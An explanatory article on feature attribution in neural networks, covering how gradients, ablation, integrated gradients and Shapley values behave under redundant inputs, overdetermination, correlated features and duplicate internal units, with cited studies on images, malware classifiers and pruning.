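# Why redundancy and distributed representations make it hard to attribute a neural network's output to its inputs

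## What it means to attribute an output to an input

Feature attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a measured value, a number for its share in that output. A doctor can use these numbers to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis, and a developer can use them to find out why a model made a mistake. The numbers are easy to compute and to draw as a heat map, but they are harder to interpret, especially when several inputs carry the same information or when the network's computation is distributed over many overlapping parts.

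A neural network is a function built from layers. In the notation of artint.info's *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks*, a section of an online textbook, the network chains n simpler functions together:

f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x)) …)

Each link in the chain is a layer, which takes a list of numbers and returns another, usually by forming weighted sums and passing each through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives good answers. The network's internal components are called units, such as single neurons, channels in an image network, or attention heads in a language model. The list of numbers a layer produces for a particular input is its representation of that input, and in a plain chain the later layers depend on the input only through this representation. The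 last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and an attribution explains one such score.

### Four formulas

The cheapest number to compute is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when feature i moves slightly and the others stay put:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the output with respect to every input feature. Each gradient is a slope that measures how the output would respond to a small change in a feature, which can differ greatly from how much the feature contributed to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The slopes show that an extra dollar in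 the second investment would add almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. Gradient × input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, gives these figures.

Gradients also vanish where a function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the one-variable network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) as an example. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though only x could have raised the output.

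Ablation takes the feature away and records the loss:

ablationᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Here x′ is the baseline, a reference input that stands for absence. Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so it has to be replaced, usually with zero, a black image or an average value. But these values can also be real data. A black pixel may mark a missing feature, or it may be part of a picture of a black cat. Ablation also needs a separate run of the network for every feature.

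Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, combines slopes with a baseline. The calculation moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example where the plain gradient fails, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½ and x changes by 2, so x's share is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough to approximate the integral.

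The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave its use on single predictions the name SHAP. Start with every feature at its baseline value, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output moves at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders of switching:

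φᵢ = (1/d!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all d! orders

P is the set of features that come before i in the order, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest are set to their baseline values. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ᵈ sets of features. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) judge this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software uses a sample of the orders or sets.

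### When the formulas agree

All four methods attribute 3 to x₁ and 2 to x₂ when f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 2x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The slopes of f are 3 and 2. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, from 5 to 2, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 2. The slopes are constant along the straight path from the baseline to the input, so their averages are also 3 and 2, and multiplying them by each feature's change of 1 gives the same values. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be added, and in both orders x₁ adds 3 and x₂ adds 2.

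The methods agree here because the function is additive, meaning it is a sum of terms that each contain one feature. Switching x₁ on therefore has the same effect whatever the values of the other features, and ablation, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all measure that effect. This is also true when the terms are nonlinear. The raw gradient matches the other methods here only because the terms are linear and both features change by 1. At the input (2, 1), it would still give 3 for x₁, while the others would give 6.

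To see why nothing weaker than additivity will do, it helps to have a property that many researchers demand of attributions. Completeness means that the shares sum to the change in output, f(x) − f(x′). Shapley values have it because in every order the successive changes lead from the baseline output to the actual one. Integrated gradients have it by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Ablation does not have it in general: with two features and a zero baseline its shares sum to 2f(x₁, x₂) − f(0, x₂) − f(x₁, 0). If ablation is to agree with a complete method at every input, that total has to equal f(x₁, x₂) − f(0, 0), and rearranging gives

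f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, 0) + f(0, x₂) − f(0, 0)

which is an additive function. Guaranteed agreement therefore forces additivity. Individual inputs can still produce agreement between some of the methods by luck, as in the product below.

| Function and input, baseline (0, 0) | Change in output | Gradient | Ablation | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ at (1, 1) | 5 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
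| x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |

In the product, neither feature has any effect without the other. Ablation assigns the whole output to each of them, while the two complete methods split it. In the minimum, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller value and so sets the output all along the path. The Shapley value splits the credit, because the output changes only when the second feature is added, whichever feature that is. Sundararajan and colleagues, who set up this comparison, concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. Attributions also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey keep the product and the input (1, 1) but move the baseline to (1, 0), and integrated gradients change from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1. Both results are correct, but the second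 compares the input with a starting point where x₁ is already present.

Ancona and colleagues state the limit more generally. They want the shares of any set of features to sum to the drop in output when those features are set to zero together. For the methods they study, which include gradient × input, integrated gradients and ablation, this holds for every set only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. One number per feature cannot separately represent the joint effect of two features. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) extends the point to a wider family of methods. All fourteen methods divide up the effects of single features and the effects of interactions, but in different proportions.

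How much the choice of attribution method matters depends on the network. In a shallow network that Ancona and colleagues trained to rate film reviews, all their methods agreed, since each word contributed more or less independently of its context. The methods disagreed on a network that classifies handwritten digits. For one image, they ranked the pixels by each method and blanked them one at a time, highest first. The ablation ranking lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients lowered it more. They suggest that deleting one white pixel hardly matters while its neighbours remain, but deleting several together does. One image is only an illustration, but disagreement is common in larger samples too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same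 prediction was below 0.5.

### Same function, different insides

Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs must get identical attributions. They reason that if an architecture is redundant, with more degrees of freedom than it needs to represent a function, training may reach either of two sets of weights that implement the function, depending on the random starting point. Without implementation invariance, the attributions could differ because of the starting point even though the function is the same.

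The four formulas above pass this test because they use only the function's values and slopes. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fail it because they propagate the score backwards through the layers using finite differences instead of derivatives. The chain rule makes the intermediate steps cancel out for derivatives, but it does not hold for finite differences.

A drawback of invariance is that it hides duplicate computation. Suppose one network computes its answer once, and another computes it twice in parallel and averages the results. If their outputs are equal for every input, their attributions are equal too, so the attributions cannot reveal the duplication. Redundancy can therefore affect these four methods only by changing the function itself, for example its response to inputs unlike any in the training data.

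### What "influence" can mean

People who ask what influenced an output may want to know any of three facts. One is whether the output depends on a given feature, meaning that it would change if that feature changed and the others stayed the same. This is a question about the function f, and the formulas above are ways to answer it.

Another is which inputs carry information about the answer. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how far the two can come apart. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, using American health survey data on 25,535 people. The model never saw body mass index. They then computed Shapley values under two definitions of v(S), the output when only the features in S are known:

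- interventional: fix the features in S and draw the others independently of them
- observational: fix the features in S and draw the others as they occur in people who have those values

The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, while the observational version gave it some because it is correlated with features that the model does use. Both are correct, because the model's prediction does not depend on body mass index, but knowing a person's body mass index still helps in guessing that prediction. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent.

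Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the two versions should depend on the purpose. They call the interventional one "true to the model" and the observational one "true to the data". To test the first claim, they took a model of loan default and reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was nearly certain in advance, because in a linear model a feature's interventional share is exactly the change that resetting it produces. In a more informative second test, they simulated a drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model on it. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist looking for genes to study would want that ranking, even though it credits genes that the model doesn't use.

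The remaining fact is the internal route by which an input affects the output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish attributing an output to input features from attributing it to components such as neurons, attention heads or subnetworks. Both use much the same tools, including ablation, but the question is different. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes part of the question about routes as which components feed which, and how strongly. Attributions of this kind should not have to satisfy implementation invariance, because two networks with the same function may well use different routes, and an investigator of routes hopes to find that difference.

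### The argument in four premises

Research on redundancy, distributed coding and robustness suggests an argument about when to trust attributions. Its premise is that attribution requires separable contributions, meaning that each feature adds a definite amount to the output whatever the other features are doing. Additive functions meet this condition, but the product x₁ × x₂ does not, because the effect of changing one input depends on the other. Defenders of Shapley values can reasonably reply that a fair rule for splitting joint credit is enough. But each feature's share then depends partly on the rule, so readers of a heat map need to know which rule produced it.

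On this argument, redundancy and distributed coding make it impossible to separate contributions. When two inputs carry the same information, a network can use either or both, and the credit can shift between them. Inside the network, several units may do the same computation, so disabling one changes little. A single feature may also be spread over many neurons, each of which helps represent many other features. Under implementation invariance, networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions. These internal arrangements therefore mainly complicate claims about the routes from input to output, and they affect claims about how the output depends on the input only by affecting the function the network computes.

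Networks also learn patterns that contribute nothing to a correct answer. According to *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018), irrelevant or barely relevant features often receive significant attributions because of quirks in the training data or the training process. Such an attribution may describe the model accurately, but it misleads a reader who takes it as evidence about which inputs carry information about the correct answer.

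The last premise is that adversarial training changes both the redundancy and the useless patterns. This training feeds the network inputs altered, within a small limit, to raise its error as much as possible. If it leaves fewer overlapping features and fewer irrelevant ones, attributions in the resulting network should be easier to trust. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) partly supports this. It reports that adversarially trained networks drop the patterns that small alterations can destroy, so they have fewer features to represent and pack them less tightly into the available dimensions. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022), however, reports more near-duplicate channels in more robust image networks. Both results can be true, because a network can keep fewer distinct features and still hold several copies of each.

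## Several inputs carrying the same information

An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient alone. Suppose a fire alarm sounds if either of its two detectors senses smoke. When both do, the alarm still sounds if either one is disconnected. Someone who tests the detectors by disconnecting them one at a time will conclude that neither had anything to do with the alarm.

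The function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

works like this alarm. For inputs of 0 or 1, it equals 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 if both are 0. At the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, the change in output is 1. The slope in x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0 when x₂ = 1, so the gradient is 0. Ablation also gives 0, because f(0, 1) is still 1. The function is symmetric, so x₂ gets 0 from both methods as well. Integrated gradients give each input ½: both inputs rise together along the straight path, and the slope falls steadily from 1 to 0, which averages ½. The Shapley value is also ½, since whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, the other adds nothing, and each comes first in half of the orders.

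The zeros and the halves are both correct, but they measure different things. The gradient and ablation measure the effect of nudging or removing one input while the other stays at 1, and both effects are zero. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide the whole rise from f(0, 0) to f(1, 1) between the inputs, so their shares must sum to 1. No removal has an effect of ½, because removing one input doesn't change the output and removing both lowers it by 1. This is one reason to attribute outputs to groups of inputs.

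When any one of n inputs is enough, ablation still gives each input 0, while the other two methods give each 1/n. If any one of a hundred pixels is enough for a classification, those two methods give each pixel 0.01, and a reader of the heat map could easily overlook them all. The shares also don't show whether the output needs all the inputs or just one. The product x₁ × x₂ needs both inputs, but its Shapley values at (1, 1) are again ½ and ½. Ablation does distinguish the two functions, giving each input 1 for the product and 0 for the alarm.

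*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses an example based on the work of the philosopher Peter Lipton. In a species of beetle, the wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if the beetle has either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, Lipton would prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, because the temperature was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues argue that this preference conflicts with splitting the outcome additively among the three causes. The conflict is milder than they suggest. If the outcome is 1 when the temperature is right and at least one mutation is present, the Shapley values are ⅔ for the temperature and ⅙ for each mutation, so the temperature still ranks first. Ablation gives 1 for the temperature and 0 for each mutation.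 That is closer to Lipton's preference, but it doesn't show that a beetle with neither mutation would have had ordinary wings.

### A model that ignores the copy

The alarm function depends on both of its inputs. Redundancy causes trouble even when the function depends on only one, provided that the data contain a copy of it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the smallest such case, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ with data in which x₂ always equals x₁. Suppose that both are −1 or 1 equally often, so the average output is 0, and that the output to explain is f(1, 1) = 1. (Janzing and colleagues use 0 and 1 as the values, which halves the shares.)

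The expected output is then as follows under the interventional definition, which ignores the correlation between the features, and the observational one (many papers call it conditional), which respects it:

| Known features | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, x₁ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ never adds anything, so the shares are 1 and 0. In the observational column, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets a share of ½. This is the same pattern as the alarm, because knowing either feature is enough to know the output. Observational Shapley values therefore turn redundancy in the data into overdetermination, even if the function itself has none.

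Adding more copies of an input shrinks each copy's share of the attribution further. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) proves this in a study of classifiers that detect malicious Windows programs. These classifiers use measurements of the program file, such as byte frequencies, byte entropy (how random the bytes look) and the text strings it contains. Many of these measurements reflect the same hidden fact, for instance that someone compressed the file to disguise its contents.

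The proof starts with a hidden factor Z and m features R₁, …, Rₘ, each a one-to-one function of Z, so that any one of them reveals Z exactly. The classifier uses only the first, which makes its output g(R₁). If no feature is known, the expected output is the average, E[g(R₁)]. If at least one is known, then Z is known, R₁ follows from it, and the expected output is the actual output g(r₁). A feature can therefore change the expected output only if it comes first in the order, and each of the m features comes first in a fraction 1/m of the orders. So every feature, used or unused, gets

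φⱼ = (g(r₁) − E[g(R₁)]) / m

If R₁ were the only feature, it would get the whole difference. With nine copies, it gets a tenth, and the copies, which the classifier ignores, get the other nine tenths. Under the interventional value, R₁ gets the whole difference however many copies there are.

Exact copies are not necessary. If the classifier uses only B, and R is correlated with B, then Mohseni and colleagues show that the observational share of R is

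φ_R = ½ (E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)])

This is half the amount by which learning R shifts the expected output. Its sign depends on the data, because a high R may go with a high g(B) in one collection of files and a low g(B) in another. For the same file and the same classifier, the unused feature R can then count as evidence of malice in the first collection and as evidence against it in the second.

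The proof does not depend on the accompanying experiment, which is harder to interpret. Mohseni and colleagues added exact copies of features to a public dataset, EMBER-2018, and computed attributions for two detectors built from decision trees. With 20 copied features, the originals lost 49.5% of their attribution in the first detector, close to the predicted half. As the number of copies rose to 100, the loss settled between 40% and 50%. In the second detector it was erratic: some groups of features lost more than 80%, while others gained. Mohseni and colleagues say that they held the detectors fixed, but they explain these patterns by how each learning algorithm chooses among identical columns, a choice it makes only during training. If they trained the detectors with the copies present, the trees may use some of the copies, and the credit that moved to them would be deserved. This reading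 fits a remark by Kumar and colleagues that TreeSHAP, a common Shapley algorithm for decision trees, cannot credit a feature that does not appear in the trees.

### The dispute over the model and the data

Janzing and colleagues consider only the interventional answer correct. They treat attribution as a causal question about a computer program whose inputs cause its output. Age, income and health may influence one another in the world, but a user of the program can change the age and leave the other inputs alone. Setting some inputs by hand therefore does not alter the distribution of the others. The interventional value is the average output after such an intervention, and it can be computed without knowing how the features influence one another in the world.

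Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational value, found it hard to compute, and approximated it by treating the features as independent. Contrary to the usual account, Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation was the right quantity from the start, and that replacing it with a more accurate estimate of the observational value makes SHAP worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, object to the observational value on similar grounds. They require that a feature get no credit if changing it never changes the model's output, a condition they call Dummy. The observational value violates this condition by giving credit to the copied input, x₂. Shapley's original axiom of the same name allows that credit because it applies to the table of expected outputs, not to f. In the table's observational column, learning x₂ moves the expected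 output from 0 to 1.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the interventional and observational values on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphone motion sensors. The interventional values came much closer to the true contributions. However, Janzing and colleagues defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average, which is the interventional value itself in a linear model, so the test could hardly have favoured the observational value.

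The main objection to the interventional value is that it requires running the model on inputs that cannot occur. With the copied input, it uses f(1, −1), although x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. This is harmless if f is simply x₁. But consider the family of models

f_c(x₁, x₂) = (1 + c)x₁ − c·x₂

On every real input x₂ equals x₁, so the output is x₁ whatever c is, and no test on real data can distinguish these models. The interventional shares at (1, 1) are 1 + c and −c, which are 1 and 0 if c = 0 but 6 and −5 if c = 5. The observational shares are ½ and ½ for every c. Because the data do not determine c, its value depends on training details such as the starting weights or a penalty on large weights. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland favour the observational value in risk management for a related reason, which is that the interventional value can give implausibly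 large attributions to highly correlated features.

Kumar and colleagues note that data analysts often construct a feature from others, such as x₃ = x₁x₂. Filling in x₃ independently of x₁ and x₂ breaks this equation, so the explanation depends on how the model extrapolates to cases absent from its training data. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that a popular SHAP algorithm generates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

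A defender of the interventional value can answer that 6 and −5 are facts about the model with c = 5. If x₁ and x₂ came from two sensors and one of them failed, the model's output would change as sharply as those numbers indicate. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor breaks needs to know c. But c matters much less to someone who wants to understand decisions in ordinary use, where the two inputs never differ.

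Another weakness of the observational value is that its shares depend on which features the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues prove this in general, and a product is a simple example. Suppose the output is x_A × x_B, where the two features are independent and average zero, and the input is (1, 1). The shares are ½ and ½. Now add a feature C to the list that is an exact copy of B. The share of A rises to ⅔, and B and C get ⅙ each, the same numbers as for the beetle. The predictions haven't changed, but B and C together now get ⅓, where B alone had ½. Kumar and colleagues point out that this affects fairness audits. If B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking one that is perfectly correlated with it, an auditor who lists both will report different numbers from an auditor of the same model who lists only B.

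Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to settle such cases with causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so if C is only a consequence of B, it always comes after B and gets no attribution. Kumar and colleagues object that the attributions then depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes. They call the choice between the two values a catch-22 and conclude that Shapley values are unsuited as a general measure of feature importance.

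Chen and colleagues wrote partly in answer to this conclusion. They accept that the two values conflict, but deny that this is a flaw, because each suits a different purpose, as in their loan and gene experiments. The observational value can also reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its designers excluded, though they concede that simply checking the correlations can do this too.

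They also found that a biologist who wants to spread credit over all the relevant genes can change the model instead. Their first model used a training penalty called the lasso, which tends to give weight to one feature in a correlated group and none to the rest. Another penalty, the elastic net, spreads the weight over the group. With two identical inputs, it gives them equal weights, which amounts to choosing c = −½ in the family above, and both kinds of Shapley value are then ½ and ½. In their simulated gene experiment, interventional values recovered more of the true genes from the elastic net than from the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while one step in computing the observational values took six hours on a laptop.

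This reply is convincing about which value suits which purpose, but the other difficulties remain. Observational shares still change with the list of features, and interventional shares still depend on inputs that never occur. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attribution works best with independent features, where the two values agree, and they suggest rewriting models to use independent underlying factors. That may be possible for a few measurements, but nobody has a ready list of such factors for the pixels of a photograph.

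### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Correlation between inputs is only a rough guide to these problems, because it ignores the answer that the model is supposed to predict. Two inputs can be correlated in ways that have nothing to do with the answer. A more exact description starts from mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Williams and Beer introduced a way to break this quantity up for two inputs, partial information decomposition. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, apply it to images. The information that X₁ and X₂ together carry about the answer Y has four parts:

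I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either input provides alone. U₁ and U₂ are unique information, which only one of the inputs provides. S is synergistic information, which appears only when both are known. By itself, X₁ provides R + U₁ and X₂ provides R + U₂. In the simplest cases, with single bits that are 0 or 1 equally often, all the information is of one kind:

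| Case | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ are both copies of Y | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | redundant |
| Y is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | synergistic |
| Y equals X₁, and X₂ is an unrelated coin toss | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | unique to X₁ |

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither bit alone helps predict the answer, but together they determine it. Synergy also makes suppressor variables useful. These are inputs that are unrelated to the answer but help to cancel noise in another input.

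Shapley values do not distinguish the first two rows. If a model computes Y perfectly, and Y is coded as −1 and 1 so that its average is 0, each input's observational share is half for both the copied bits and the exclusive-or. Yet either copied bit is enough to predict Y, whereas the exclusive-or requires both inputs. Real data contain both patterns. Mohseni and colleagues found clusters of overlapping features in two malware datasets, while in a third, the strongest relation was synergy between groups of features that describe how a file is laid out and signed. They argue that redundancy distorts observational values, and that synergy distorts interventional ones, because replacing one part of a meaningful combination with a random draw destroys the combination.

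The decomposition has four unknowns but only three measurable quantities (the information about Y in X₁, in X₂ and in the two together), so one of the unknowns needs a separate definition. Williams and Beer define R, the redundant information. Their formula is too hard to compute for images, but if all the variables follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, it reduces to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). This compares only how much information each input carries, not whether it is the same information. If Y is the sum of two independent inputs of equal variance plus some noise, each input carries the same amount of information about Y, and the formula counts all of it as redundant, although the inputs have nothing in common.

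### How redundant images are

Ramesh and colleagues measured redundancy more directly, by hiding most of each image and training networks on what remained. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns that run from coarse to fine, much as a sound can be written as a sum of low and high notes. They filtered the images to keep only one band of these patterns at a time, with separate bands containing separate parts of the original image. They trained a new network on each band and tested it on images filtered in the same way. They repeated this with two other ways of dividing up an image, including principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the images vary along them.

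On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, networks reached more than 60% accuracy on every frequency band. People cannot recognise images reduced to one of the fine-detail bands, but a network trained on that band still got about 65%. Adding more bands improved accuracy, but by less and less. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because a new band would mostly bring information that the others already supplied. The same pattern appeared when networks estimated depth or motion, or labelled the regions of street scenes.

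The redundancy is uneven, however. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, five principal directions account for 90% of the variation between images, and the last band of directions gave an accuracy of only 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. Ramesh and colleagues also computed the partial information decomposition for pairs of bands and found much redundant and synergistic information, but little unique information outside the top band. They treated the class labels as Gaussian, which they say could be a poor approximation. The decomposition is weaker evidence than the results from the trained networks, both for this reason and because the formula for R is weak.

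A network trained on complete images does not draw on all of these sources. Ramesh and colleagues tested such a network on ImageNet pictures without the coarse patterns, and its accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of guessing. The filtered pictures still held enough information for about 65% accuracy, but this network could not use it. Part of the drop may have occurred because the filtered pictures were unlike those the network was trained on, a problem that researchers try to avoid by retraining after removal. Even so, the network resembles the model that reads x₁ and ignores x₂. The fine detail would get credit from an attribution that is true to the data but little from one that is true to the model.

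In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep a trained network's confidence above a threshold when average values replace all the other pixels. Their method finds such a subset by masking pixels step by step, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the confidence least. It tests whether inputs are sufficient, whereas ablation usually tests whether an input is necessary. In the alarm function, neither input is necessary because each is sufficient on its own.

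On CIFAR-10, the average subset that gave 99% confidence contained less than 5% of the image. Carter and colleagues then kept 5% of each test image, about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. A network that classified 92.5% of the full images correctly was just as accurate on these pixels alone, and its average confidence was slightly higher. With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, its accuracy was 10%. Four people shown only the selected pixels classified 19% of the images correctly. On ImageNet, a network needed 9% of an image on average to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they were mainly on the rim of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

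Other networks can also learn to classify images from these remnants. New networks trained and tested on only the selected 5% of CIFAR-10 pixels did nearly as well as networks trained on full images, even when their architecture differed from that of the network that selected the pixels. Newly trained networks reached 50% to 54% accuracy on randomly selected pixels, so even a random 5% of an image carries a good deal of information about the class. The results for the selected pixels probably overstate how much information the pixels contain. The selection aimed to preserve the class that the original network predicted, so the positions of the surviving pixels may themselves reveal the class.

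The pixels that suffice for one network often do not suffice for another. One network classified 94.8% of its own remnants correctly, but a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Networks of two other designs scored 29.2% and 27.5% on the same remnants. So networks can learn many different sets of patterns from the same data, and the random start affects which set a network learns. Averaging the outputs of several networks gave larger sufficient subsets, presumably because the combined prediction needs the patterns of several members at once.

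Even for a single network, more than one set of pixels can be sufficient. Carter and colleagues developed a faster, gradient-based version of their search for large images. On CIFAR-10, it selected pixels near the edges of the image and produced different heat maps from the original search. Both versions check their subsets against the network, so both maps show sufficient pixels. A reader who saw only one map could easily mistake it for the only explanation.

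### Redundant training examples

The same problem arises when researchers attribute what a network has learned to individual training examples. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained image networks on a tenth of ImageNet and studied two concepts, snakes and sharp transitions from fine to coarse texture. To test whether a network had learned a concept, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect it from the outputs of one of the network's layers. They then used an attribution method called TRAK to score each training image by its importance to the probe's predictions. They removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images, retrained the networks on the rest, and trained new probes. The new probes detected both concepts as accurately as before, and in the same layer.

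Konz and colleagues conclude that networks learn a concept from a broad range of examples rather than a few crucial ones. The scores support this, since most examples of a concept had similar scores. The largest removal was also drastic, because the training set contained only about 2,190 pictures of snakes. But the images used to train the probes, including those of snakes, never changed, so general visual features learned from other animals may have been enough for the probe to pick out snakes. TRAK may also have failed to find the images that mattered most. For the texture concept, Konz and colleagues measured the probe's accuracy on only 20 images, too few to detect a small decline.

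## Several parts of a network doing the same work

Redundancy can also arise inside a network, even one with a single input. Suppose that two units both relay the input x, so that h₁ = x and h₂ = x, and that the output is

f(x) = min(1, h₁ + h₂)

At x = 1 the units h₁ and h₂ add up to 2, and the minimum cuts this to 1. Setting only one of them to zero leaves a sum of 1, so the output is still 1. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. The units overdetermine the output, just as the two detectors overdetermine the fire alarm.

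Ablating the input does give the right answer. Setting x to zero turns off both relays, so the output falls from 1 to 0 and x gets a share of 1. Integrated gradients also give 1, since the slope is 2 up to x = ½ and 0 after that. Only the plain gradient fails, because it is 0 at x = 1, where the output is already flat.

A comparison with three similar networks shows that the minimum, not the duplicate unit, causes the zero gradient. All four networks output 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0.

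| Network | Gradient in x | Ablating x | Ablating one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| two relays, output min(1, h₁ + h₂) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| one unit h = 2x, output min(1, h) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| two relays, output ½(h₁ + h₂) | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| one relay, output h | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The one-unit and two-unit networks with a minimum both have a gradient of 0 because their output has stopped rising. The number of units affects only the last column.

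### When internal redundancy reaches the inputs

Both networks that take a minimum compute min(1, 2x), so any attribution method that satisfies implementation invariance gives their inputs the same attributions. The duplicate unit complicates only claims about single units.

Redundancy inside a network can also affect attribution to its inputs if the duplicate routes carry different inputs. If h₁ relays x₁ and h₂ relays x₂, the output is min(1, x₁ + x₂). For inputs of 0 or 1, this is the same as the alarm function, so ablating either input alone at (1, 1) does not change the output.

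Removing an input can also bring a backup route into play. Suppose that h₁ = x₁ and that a backup unit passes on x₂ only to the extent that x₁ is missing, so h₂ = (1 − x₁)x₂. The output is

h₁ + h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

which is once more the alarm function. At the input (1, 1), h₂ is 0, so everything that arrived at the output came from x₁. Yet the function is symmetric, and all four methods give the two inputs equal shares. Those shares are accurate about how the output depends on the inputs. They are misleading only to a reader who takes them as a description of the route.

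### How common duplicate units are

Trained networks contain many units they could do without. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Frivolous Units*, trained image networks at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. They call a unit prunable if removing it hardly changes the network's answers, and they estimated how many units were prunable by removing units at random until a fifth of the answers changed. They call a unit redundant if a weighted sum of other units in its layer can reproduce its activity, and they estimated how many were redundant by counting the principal components needed to account for 95% of the variation in a layer.

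On ImageNet, each doubling of the width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.2 to 3.9 and the number of redundant units by 1.8 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10, both numbers roughly doubled or nearly tripled. They grew even when the images had random labels and the networks could only memorise them. Small random starting weights tended to produce more prunable units and large ones more redundant units, so two networks of the same design can differ in how well they withstand ablation just because their starting weights differed.

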